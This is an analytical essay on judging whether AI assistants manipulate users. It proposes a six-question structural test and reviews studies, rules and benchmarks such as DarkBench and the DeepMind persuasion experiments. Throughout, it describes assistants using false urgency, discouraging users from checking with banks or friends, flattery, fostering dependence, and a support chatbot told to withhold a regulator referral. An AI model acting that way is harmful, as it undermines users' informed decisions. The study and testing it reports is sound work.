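WhatsApp, which Meta owns, told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and had appeared on the pages because of a bug. A spokesperson said the company wanted its chatbots to give the best advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice." Redact found the notes still in place on October 15 and gone by October 18. *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same account of the company's reply.

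That explanation fits the note about legal action quite well. A company has good reasons to stop a chatbot from interpreting the law, and the note still referred users to someone independent who could. The explanation is less convincing for the note about deleted accounts. Telling someone that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice, and WhatsApp already tells people in its European privacy policy that they can complain to one.

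The notes do not prove what the chatbot told anyone, but they show why withheld remedies are hard to find by reading conversations. A locked-out user would have received a polite and accurate answer about waiting periods, and a reviewer could notice the omission only if they knew that a regulator handles such complaints. In this case, someone found it because the company had accidentally published the chatbot's instructions.

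### How often people check AI answers

Surveys differ widely on how often people verify what AI tells them. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. Those who verified mostly looked for more information online or read the sources the AI provided. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites much lower rates of checking. In an EY survey, fewer than one in three users verified AI content, and in a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of respondents said they always verify factual content.

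Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the questions were worded. Someone who checked one medical answer last month can truthfully say both that they sometimes verify answers and that they usually don't.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could click a button to open a web search, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted a website that was not an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 never consulted one.

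The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sites, so checking seems to have depended on the user's habits rather than on any sign that the answer was wrong. Relying on users to notice when they need a second opinion is therefore risky.

Some participants got a warm version of the chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" They were no less likely to check its answers than participants who got the neutral version, but they agreed with its wrong answers more often.

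Visiting ordinary websites had no measurable effect on accuracy, but consulting another AI tool improved it overall. The researchers had chosen questions that confuse search engines as well as chatbots, so this was a hard test for web searches. We can infer little from it about the value of ringing a bank or seeing a doctor.

In the real conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the replies that could be classified. This figure doesn't include checking outside the conversation, such as opening another tab or asking a friend.

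### Whether a prompt to check changes decisions

If few people check reliably, an assistant could remind them to. In Biswas and Lin's data, the odds that users asked for evidence rather than simply accepting an answer were about 23% higher when the answer suggested verifying it. But a chatbot may suggest checking mainly when its answer is doubtful or the subject is serious, and users might have questioned those answers anyway.

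Experiments give better evidence about cause, and their results are mixed. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which prompts to deliberate reduced people's reliance on bad advice, although people liked those prompts less. Showing sources could also help users reject wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial with 400 participants in which a standing disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions. But these measures generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants grew more confident after poor decisions.

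In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues tested labels showing a chatbot's confidence or sources. The labels had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy the chatbot seemed, and these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment did not measure whether participants checked the answer themselves.

A general warning can make people more doubtful without telling them what to doubt. A specific one, such as "ask the fund for its total annual charge and compare it with two others," should work better, though these experiments did not test that. They tested encouragement to check, so they do not show how much harm an assistant does by discouraging it. The people most affected may be those who check only some of the time. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, 54 of the 199 participants did this, while the rest looked at other websites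 either every time or never.

### When the other source really is unreliable

A good adviser sometimes has to criticise other sources. If a user plans to check a cancer treatment on a website that sells it, the assistant should point out that the site sells the treatment. Looking things up can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online to evaluate false news made people more likely to believe it. A test that treated every criticism of a source as blocked verification would penalise some of the most useful things a chatbot can say.

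The savings example is harder to judge than the cancer website. Suppose the assistant says that the bank makes money from deposits and so has a reason to discourage the move. This is true, and the user should probably consider it. But hearing it also makes the user less likely to make the call, and the assistant's own company has just as strong an interest in the fund.

An honest assistant that thinks the bank is biased can go on to suggest someone better, such as an independent financial adviser who earns nothing from the sale, disclose its own company's interest, and give a reason the user can test. Saying "The bank earns money on your deposit, so ask it what rate it would pay you to stay" leaves the user better prepared for the call, while saying "Banks always say that" gives them a reason not to call.

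Suggesting another source can still be a trick if the assistant sends the user to a review site that its own company runs. *Etridge* addresses a similar risk by having the bank ask the wife to name her solicitor, so that her husband does not choose for her. An assistant could likewise explain what makes an adviser independent and let the user pick one. That would not help a user who trusts only a dishonest cousin, and the assistant may have to say plainly that the cousin is wrong. Whether this blocks a check or gives a fair warning depends on whether the criticism is true, which a reviewer cannot determine from the structure of the decision alone.

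## The structural test written out, and where it errs

No court, regulator or AI company has adopted a structural test for conversations with AI systems. The version below is assembled from existing parts. Its questions about timing and outside advice come from *Odorizzi*, and its question about whether refusing is as easy as accepting comes from Strahilevitz's symmetry principle. Its question about who gains comes from *Etridge*, where a bank had to take extra care because the deal appeared to offer the wife nothing.

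### Six questions about a decision

1. Pressed action: what specific act is the system pushing the user toward?
2. Time: how long does the system leave the user to decide, and how long could the user wait before losing something that matters?
3. Refusal: does saying no, or doing nothing, take more effort than saying yes?
4. Outside checks: does the system discourage the user from checking its claims or consulting someone independent?
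5. Reversibility: if the user goes ahead and regrets it, how much can they undo, and at what cost?
6. Benefit: who gains if the user does what the system urges?

A reviewer has to first name the action the user is being pressed to take, because the other answers depend on it. When a companion app holds back "one more thing" until the user replies, it is pressing the user to stay in the chat, so refusing means leaving. A reviewer who thought the app was pressing the user to listen to a remark would find nothing wrong.

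The question about time compares A, the time the system allows, with W, the time the user could wait before losing something that matters. If A is shorter than W, the system has taken W − A away from the decision. Suppose a user asks on Tuesday about a conference that sells cheap tickets until Friday. If the assistant says "book tonight" rather than "book by Friday", it takes away three days.

Only constraints that the system creates, exaggerates or exploits should count. Someone who starts a tax return on the last evening has little time, but the assistant did not cause that. The officials in *Odorizzi* did not cause the teacher's exhaustion either, but they exploited it, so it should count.

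Reversibility and benefit affect how much a constraint matters, but they are not constraints in themselves. A tattoo is hard to undo and every shop gains from its sales, but neither fact constrains the customer's decision. An hour is enough time to decide on a shirt that the shop will take back, but too little to decide on selling a house.

No experiment shows how to combine the answers. Luguri and Strahilevitz's countdown made no detectable difference while their obstruction did, so the constraints should not all get the same weight. A reasonable rule is to treat one constraint as a reason to ask for an explanation, and two or more as evidence of manipulation unless the explanation concerns the user's own interests. If the user cannot undo the act, one constraint may be enough evidence. The judges in the widow's case drew a similar inference from unexplained haste.

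### The savings example, line by line

Suppose the conversation begins at 8 p.m. and the joining fee is $40.

| Question | Answer | Constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed action | Moving $20,000 into this fund by midnight | – |
| Time | Four hours allowed; waiting longer costs $40 | Yes |
| Refusal | The user can type "no" once, though the assistant offers no other fund | Slight |
| Outside checks | The assistant suggests not bothering the bank | Yes |
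| Reversibility | The user can sell, but may pay a withdrawal charge or get back less | Adds some weight |
| Benefit | The app's owner, and perhaps the user | Adds some weight |

The answer about time depends on the words "something that matters." The $40 fee is 0.2% of the money at stake, too little to justify skipping a week's research. If any cost of waiting counted, A and W would both be four hours and the assistant would pass, as would any shop that ended a one-dollar discount at midnight. For a user moving $400, the same fee would be 10%, and midnight would be a much better reason to hurry. The test has no formula for where between these the fee becomes important, so the reviewer has to decide.

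The assistant placed two clear constraints on the user's decision, and the company gains from the transfer, so the assistant needs to justify what it said. It could have made the same recommendation, with the same fund and waiver, and avoided the problem by saying, "The waiver ends tonight and saves you $40. The fund will still be open tomorrow, so ring your bank first if you'd like to."

### Definitions based on hidden aims, incentives and mechanisms

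Much recent work on AI still treats manipulation as hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines it as an AI system covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often use the word for influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. Under this approach, an assistant is manipulative if it recommends a fund because its owner earns a secret commission, even if it does so calmly and sets no deadline. The six questions would reveal who benefits, but that fact counts only in addition to a constraint, so if a reviewer found no constraint, the structural test would miss this case.

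*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that a definition could use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It defines each in a way that can apply to a machine.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases its reward in training. Researchers can represent this with a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show what affects what. If a path runs from the system's action to its reward through the user's behaviour, the system has an incentive to change that behaviour. The diagram for an assistant trained to maximise the money users move into funds would contain such a path, while the diagram for one trained only on whether its answers were accurate might not.

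A system may have an incentive and never act on it, so Carroll and colleagues add intent. A system has intent, in their sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness. One approach they discuss is to change the effects of a system's actions and see whether it adapts. If the investment assistant stopped mentioning the midnight deadline once transfers no longer earned it reward, that would suggest it had been using the deadline to get transfers.

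Looking at incentives can expose manipulation that places no constraint on the user. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that draws people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent so much time on it. They can close the page whenever they like, so the recommender would probably pass a structural test. But examining incentives requires knowing how a company trained its system, which a transcript does not show.

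Covertness causes more trouble. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Neither category fits the people in De Freitas's experiment who told Jessie a second time that they were leaving. They knew what Jessie was doing and did not accept it, but nobody had coerced them, since they could leave by pressing the "End Conversation" button on the screen.

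Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, count neither coercion nor nudging as harmful manipulation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the six questions as a definition, as is Joseph Raz's view that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options. A regulator deciding whether to intervene might not mind.

El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by its mechanisms: an output is manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. They include influence that counters a person's reasoning as well as influence that bypasses it. A fitness coach who shames a client's body may be manipulative even though the client knows what is happening and can cancel at any time. The six questions could easily miss the shaming because it doesn't affect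 the client's time or options.

It is hard to decide when an output exploits a bias. People tend to feel losses more than equal gains, and a midnight deadline uses that tendency, but so does a doctor who tells a patient what they stand to lose by smoking. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that manipulation and rational persuasion are hard to separate in practice, since many conversations contain both.

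Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2024), in *Regulating AI*, seem closer to a structural test. Borrowing from Shlomo Cohen, they say that manipulation distorts the form or structure of a judgement, while deception distorts its content by supplying false information. But they mean the structure of a person's thinking, not of the situation. In one of their examples, a platform shows a slightly racist user increasingly extreme posts until the views seem normal. This may badly distort the user's judgement, but the user has unlimited time and can leave whenever they want.

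### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025. It prohibits an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

- it uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques"
- its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
- it causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken
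- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm

The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, covered only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm. As Zhong and colleagues recount, the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques in June 2023, after critics said the draft gave too little protection. But the Parliament did not define these techniques.

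The word "purposefully" could have made the ban depend on what a developer wanted. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the law was final, proposed interpreting the word according to the same idea of intent that Carroll and colleagues use. On that reading, a systematic pattern of manipulation aimed at an outcome would count as purposeful, but not an accident. The Commission also accepts, in its February 2025 guidelines, that a system may learn manipulative techniques from training without anyone intending it.

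The law does not require covertness either. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* likewise treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation.

Article 5 covers subliminal cues, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. A structural test would miss these because they do not change the time, options or exits a user has. Article 5's advantage here is mostly theoretical so far, since Zhong and colleagues found no concrete evidence that AI systems had used subliminal techniques on people.

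The savings example would probably escape the ban. If the user ends the year $900 better off, significant harm is hard to show. Even if the fund fell by 5%, the user would lose $1,000 of $20,000, and an authority would still have to show that the assistant caused the decision.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models allows Claude to influence people through evidence, sound argument, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses and treats any influence Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. Businesses that build products on Claude cannot direct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency.

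The disclosure rule tests for hiddenness without requiring anyone to find out what the user noticed. The investment assistant could comfortably say "I mentioned midnight because the waiver ends then," but would be less comfortable saying "I mentioned midnight because you were about to ring the bank." Checking whether the deadline is true would not distinguish these two uses of it. However, an outside reviewer has to guess what the assistant would have been willing to admit.

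The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public rules for its models, said the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own." Steering could include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints." This list covers one-sided information much more directly than the six questions do.

But the agenda in the savings example belongs to the app's owner. The 2025 edition gave developers wide freedom to customise the assistant. In one of its examples, a developer could tell the model to argue against affirmative action, even though the user might not know about it. OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibited some forms of intentional deception, but an honest, one-sided sales pitch might not break them.

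The same edition also gave an example about isolation, in which a user who feels misunderstood considers no longer speaking to any of their friends. A good reply suggests telling the friends how the user feels or talking to someone else the user trusts. A bad reply says that people let you down and that it might be easier to focus on "what you already have here with me." The bad reply would also fail the question about outside checks.

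OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a version organised around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This aim is more demanding than leaving the decision structure alone, since an assistant could avoid every constraint in the test and still do nothing to help a confused user.

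Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the two editions and quotes a passage saying that the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can say they might regret it but should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. For manipulation, the difficult cases include those where good advice constrains the user.

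### Emergencies, filing deadlines and scam warnings

Suppose a user writes that his wife's face is drooping on one side and her speech is slurred. The assistant replies, "Call an ambulance now. Don't wait to see if it passes." The reply allows him almost no time and tells him not to deliberate. A reviewer who looked only for urgent words would flag it as manipulation.

This case passes the six questions because these are signs of a stroke and she needs treatment as soon as possible. A and W are both close to zero. The ambulance crew are independent of the assistant and can examine her, so the action the assistant urges is itself an outside check. Nobody at the AI company gains from the call.

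The assistant may also turn out to be wrong. If it tells a man with crushing chest pain to go to hospital and he learns there that he has indigestion, W was in fact unlimited, but the advice was still good. A reviewer should estimate W from what the assistant could reasonably have known at the time. Otherwise the test would count against cautious advice whenever the worst did not happen.

A filing deadline is easier to check. At 9 p.m. on January 31, someone in the UK asks for help with an online tax return due at midnight. The assistant tells them to file tonight because the tax authority charges an initial £100 penalty for filing late. The authority set the deadline and the assistant reported it correctly, so the advice doesn't take away any time the user actually had.

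The result changes if the assistant belongs to a company that charges £50 to submit returns, and it urges the user to "file with us before midnight." The assistant is now pressing the user to buy a service as well as to file, although the user can file for free on the government's website. The midnight deadline is a good reason to file but not to pay this company. A reviewer who wrote down only "file the return" as the pressed action would miss this.

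A warning about a scammer can resemble blocked verification. Suppose a user says that someone from the bank is on the phone and wants them to move their savings to a safe account. The assistant replies, "Hang up now and don't speak to him again." This rushes the user and cuts them off from another person. If the assistant belongs to a banking app, it may also make the transfer harder to complete.

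But the caller is not an independent check, because he gains from the payment. The assistant can make its advice easier to accept by adding "ring the number on the back of your card," which gives the user a better source. Reversibility also strongly favours the warning, because a user who waits can still make the transfer tomorrow if the caller is genuine, while a user who pays a thief may never get the money back.

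Pressure to wait is usually less worrying than pressure to act, because waiting tends to leave the user free to act later or not at all. Strokes and tax deadlines are exceptions, because a user who waits too long loses the chance to get treatment or file on time.

### What a reviewer can judge without knowing the truth

Each of these cases depended on a fact outside the conversation. The reviewer had to know that a stroke is urgent, that the tax deadline was real and that the caller was probably a thief. Deadlines can't be judged without such facts, because W is a fact about the world. A structural test that ignored truth would have to treat "call an ambulance now" and "buy before midnight" alike.

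The test's advantage is that a reviewer can answer some of its other questions without such facts. For example, they can count the messages needed to subscribe and to cancel, and an imbalance between the two would remain even if every message were true.

A reviewer can also recognise general isolation without investigating anyone. "Don't discuss this with your family, your friends or your bank" tells the user not to consult nearly everyone who might disagree, and the assistant cannot know that all of them are unreliable. But to judge whether a warning about one named person is fair, the reviewer needs facts about that person.

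Reviewers can therefore begin with obstruction and isolation, which they can often judge from the transcript alone, and then check any deadline that seems to have influenced the user. A small team reading thousands of conversations could not look up every promotion, but it could look up those that come with a suggestion not to tell anyone.

### Persuasion by facts

The structural test also misses some conduct that many people would call manipulative. Carroll and colleagues mention someone who tries to stop another person boarding a plane by telling them about recent crashes. The crashes are real, but mentioning them gives a misleading impression of the danger. The traveller has hours until the flight, can board as easily as leave, and can ask anyone about air safety, so this conduct would pass every question about constraints.

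*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they packed their replies with factual claims. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it about 27% more persuasive than only telling it to persuade.

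The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims and rated about 19% as more inaccurate than accurate. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive, including asking them for more facts, also tended to make them less accurate.

Nothing in these conversations resembles the pressure on Odorizzi. Participants could disagree, stop responding or look things up later. Often the models weren't pressing them to act either, because they were trying to change opinions. A check for truth would work much better here than the structural test, at least with the false claims.

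Treating many claims made quickly as a constraint would not save the structural test, because it would flag informative answers along with dishonest ones. A good history teacher also makes many claims in ten minutes. The burden on the user is real. If a chatbot makes 25 claims in ten minutes and each takes two minutes to check, verifying them all would take 50 minutes, which may help explain why false claims go unchallenged. But the reviewer would still have to find out which claims were false.

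One-sided selection is harder still, because neither approach catches it reliably. The investment assistant accurately reported that the fund had beaten the savings account over five years. If the fund had lost a third of its value the year before that period began, the statement would still be true, but the choice of period would hide the loss. To find the omission, someone must know what a fair summary would contain. Even honest advisers can leave out an important fact because they don't know it. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a person who reasonably persuades someone to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

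### Flattery

Praise places no constraint on a decision, so the structural test does not cover it, which may be a large gap. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in 1,000 scenarios, each a four-turn conversation with a simulated user, and scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies. Flattering feedback averaged above 3 and encouraging dependence averaged between 2 and 3, while false urgency and emotional blackmail averaged below 1.

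Hidden instructions gave the models an objective, so these figures do not show how often ordinary assistants flatter people. But they suggest that a test built around deadlines would focus on one of the rarer tactics. The models never flatly denied facts or doubled down on a falsehood in any of the 13,000 conversations, which Yue and colleagues attribute to safety training that penalises such open hostility.

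Rarer tactics may still do more damage. In averages for each model and type of scenario, higher scores for false urgency went with lower resistance from the simulated user (a correlation of −0.59). For flattering feedback, the correlation was −0.33. This is weak evidence about people, because GPT-4o played the user in every conversation and also did the scoring.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In its experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

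Someone who has fallen out with her brother could have such a conversation over a whole weekend, with her phone beside her and nobody rushing her. The assistant never tells her not to call him, but it makes her less inclined to by agreeing that he behaved badly. The effect is similar to blocked verification, but a reviewer reading the messages would see only sympathy.

A beginner who has written a good first poem deserves to hear that it is good, so treating all praise as suspicious would be a poor solution. To recognise flattery, a reviewer has to judge whether the praise fits the work, or whether the assistant would have praised worse work just as much. The reviewer can sometimes test the second by submitting a weaker poem, or by presenting the brother's side of the argument as the user's own.

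### Slow dependence

Dependence can develop even if no single conversation looks wrong. Suppose a man asks an assistant to write a difficult message to his sister. It does this well, so he comes back the next day, and after six months he sends her nothing he has written himself. Each draft was helpful, and he could have ignored any of them. The only pressed action one could write down is to keep using the assistant, and the assistant may never have suggested that.

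Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) looked for related problems in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It used automated classifiers to find conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases occurred in roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations.

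These cases are rare, but if the same rate applied, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 770 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The researchers measured potential rather than actual distortion, and a single conversation rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

Users often asked the assistant what to do or say and accepted the answer with little resistance. They tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others at the time. But where they seemed to have acted on the assistant's value judgements or scripts, their ratings fell below the usual level. Satisfaction right after a conversation is therefore a poor sign that the user kept control of a decision.

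Probably not all of this is manipulation. Someone who pays an accountant to do their taxes depends on the accountant, and nobody objects. The man in the example may have decided that he writes badly and would rather not argue with his sister. Whether his case is manipulation seems to depend on whether he would approve of the arrangement if he thought about it.

For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues suggest finding out by asking people in advance how much time they want to spend on a platform over the next month. An assistant could ask a similar question about help with personal messages, and later compare the answer with how much help the person requested. If the man had wanted help with one message a week and now asks for ten a day, that is a reason to raise the subject with him. This works only if someone can see his behaviour over several months, which raises privacy concerns.

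### A combined test

Since these failures have different causes, a combined test could use three checks. A truth check would cover false claims and serious omissions. The structural test would cover constraints on a particular decision. A third check would cover patterns of flattery and dependence across many conversations.

| Case | Truth check | Structural test | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
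| Savings example | Passes | Flags | Too short to judge |
| "Call an ambulance now" for a stroke | Passes | Passes | Too short to judge |
| Political argument with many false claims | Flags | Passes | Too short to judge |
| Real crashes used to discourage flying | Flags if the reviewer looks for omissions | Passes | Too short to judge |
| Six months of writing every message | Passes | Passes | Flags if the user wanted less |

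If the test counts a conversation as manipulative only when all three checks flag it, it will miss every case in the table. Article 5 has a similar weakness, because each of its conditions can fail separately.

Flagging a conversation if any one of the three checks does would catch more manipulation but also raise more false alarms. Suppose each check wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, and the errors are independent. A harmless conversation would then pass all three checks about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), so the combined test would wrongly flag about 14%. For a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that is roughly 140,000 false alarms, compared with 50,000 from a single check.

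The checks should probably stay separate, with the result naming the problem each one found. A developer can see what to fix from "this assistant invented a deadline" but not from a manipulation score of 6. A single flag could then be enough for a company to read the conversation or change a prompt. A regulator considering a fine should want more evidence, such as the same constraint in hundreds of conversations and an operator who knew about it and left it in place.

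## Finding manipulation in AI conversations

To show that the same constraint appears in hundreds of conversations, a regulator has to find those conversations among perhaps millions. Nobody can read that many, so researchers usually do most of the reading with an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's output.

### The usual procedure

Most studies follow the same five steps:

1. Define each tactic closely enough for two readers to apply it.
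2. Have people label a sample of conversations.
3. Write instructions that get an LLM judge to apply the same labels.
4. Compare the judge's labels with people's.
5. Run the judge on the remaining conversations and count.

Disagreement among the people in step 2 is hard to fix later. Suppose the tactic is discouraging the user from checking with someone else, and an assistant writes "I wouldn't bother the bank with this." One person may label that manipulation and another friendly advice. If people can't agree on the label, the judge has no correct label to match.

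Three measures show how well a judge performs. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of manipulative cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

In the largest study of this kind, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments using Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health.

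Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read cards that argued for one side. The rest discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges, without knowing that it had a goal. In half of these conversations, the researchers had instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition.

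The finance experiments resembled the savings example. American participants believed they were testing an AI investment platform and divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. After the conversation, they could stake a $1 bonus on their choice.

The researchers looked for eight tactics, which they took from El-Sayed and colleagues' earlier work:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
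- blaming or maligning another group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Three of these overlap with the structural test. False urgency affects the time a user has, guilt makes refusing harder, and doubt about other people discourages the user from checking elsewhere. Despite its name, false urgency doesn't require a false deadline. Its definition covers pressure from "emphasising a limited timeframe," so a judge could apply it to the real midnight deadline in the savings example. None of the eight covers leaving out options or making the user refuse repeatedly.

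### How well the judge matched people

To check their judge, Akbulut and colleagues collected 499 model responses from 271 conversations. Crowd workers supplied 5,401 labels, with more from experts and the researchers.

The judge had 94.8% accuracy, 92.8% precision and 93.8% recall on clear examples that experts had labelled. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its precision to 69.9% on a harder set, which the researchers assembled from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

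The harder set contained no obviously harmless responses, so these figures understate how well the judge would do on ordinary conversations. People had trouble with the set too. Experts who labelled a small sample agreed with the judge at 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. They agreed with laypeople at −0.046, slightly worse than chance.

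Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has a more stable grasp of the tactics than laypeople do. That may be true, but 0.15 is also close to chance. The judge can recognise a blatant guilt trip, but on borderline cases there was hardly any human consensus for it to match.

The researchers ran the judge only on the policy conversations, because they had validated it only on that subject. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the model had only a goal. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common tactics.

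The second figure matters more for ordinary products, because a company can easily give an assistant a sales goal without asking it to manipulate anyone. It is also a rate per response. If each response independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a tactic, about 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one.

False alarms probably don't explain most of the 8.8%. In separate conversations with simulated users, the researchers told the model simply to help the user decide, and the judge flagged 1.9% of its responses. Even if all those flags were wrong, a similar error rate would account for less than a quarter of the 8.8%.

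Rates were also higher with simulated users in the other two conditions, at 64.5% when the model was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a goal. Both are more than double the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think the simulated users behaved differently from real ones, so a test that relies on them may overestimate how often a model manipulates people.

### Propensity and efficacy

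Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is the effect on people's beliefs and actions. If propensity reliably predicted efficacy, testers could estimate the harm from transcripts alone. The table shows how many participants switched sides, among those who initially disagreed with the model or the cards.

| Subject | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | Cards |
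|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy experiments, the share of responses containing a manipulative tactic more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but switching differed by only about three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Both versions of the model did much better than the cards. Most of the model's influence therefore seems to have come from something other than these tactics, such as its arguments or the chance to ask questions.

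How often a model manipulates doesn't reliably show how many minds it changes. Someone who objects to manipulation itself, whatever its results, should count tactics, while someone worried about losses should measure what people do. In finance, 62% of people who talked to the model instructed to manipulate staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read the cards.

Results also varied by subject and country. The model did best in finance and worst in health, where the cards were unusually persuasive. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company that tests its investment assistant on British users can't assume that the results will hold in India.

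Akbulut and colleagues also checked which tactics were associated with changes of mind. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while maligning others and casting doubt on the user's surroundings were associated with more. The team revised these results after finding a data filtering error, and they are only correlations. The model may have used appeals to fear when a participant was already resisting, in which case those appeals might not have caused the lack of change. To test whether a tactic affects changes of mind, researchers would have to assign tactics at random.

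The researchers didn't correct for running many tests. Checking five tactics against four outcomes, for example, would produce about one significant result even if none of the tactics mattered. They also left out any tactic with 150 or fewer observations, so we can't tell from the analysis whether a rare tactic is powerful.

The experiments also provide little evidence about blocked verification. The researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window because a quick search would have shown that the charities in the policy experiments didn't exist. This kept the experiments believable but removed a check that ordinary users have. We don't know how many people would have looked something up and changed their minds back, or whether casting doubt on other sources would have stopped them.

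In finance, the researchers counted asking to see a professional adviser as a sign of commitment to the chosen investment, whereas under a structural test, seeing an adviser before investing is a safeguard. About 20% of those who talked to the model asked for an adviser, compared with 17% of those who read the cards, but the difference was not significant.

### DarkBench and newer benchmarks

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. It has 660 prompts, written with help from language models and designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern. Each of 14 models answered every prompt once, and three LLM judges labeled all 9,240 replies. The table shows the results from two of the judges and how well each agreed with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa.

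| Category | Rate, GPT-4o as judge | Rate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Kappa, GPT-4o | Kappa, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking: changing the meaning of a text the user wants reworded | 79% | 49% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| User retention: fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 49% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Harmful generation: producing dangerous content | 55% | 56% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Anthropomorphization: seeming to be a person | 35% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.75 |
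| Brand bias: favouring the developer's products | 29% | 15% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Sycophancy: untruthfully reinforcing the user's beliefs | 13% | 4% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| All categories | 48% | 32% | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The third judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave an average of 43%. All three judges labelled the same replies, so the headline rate depends heavily on the judge. Their results were closest on harmful generation, where they also agreed most with people.

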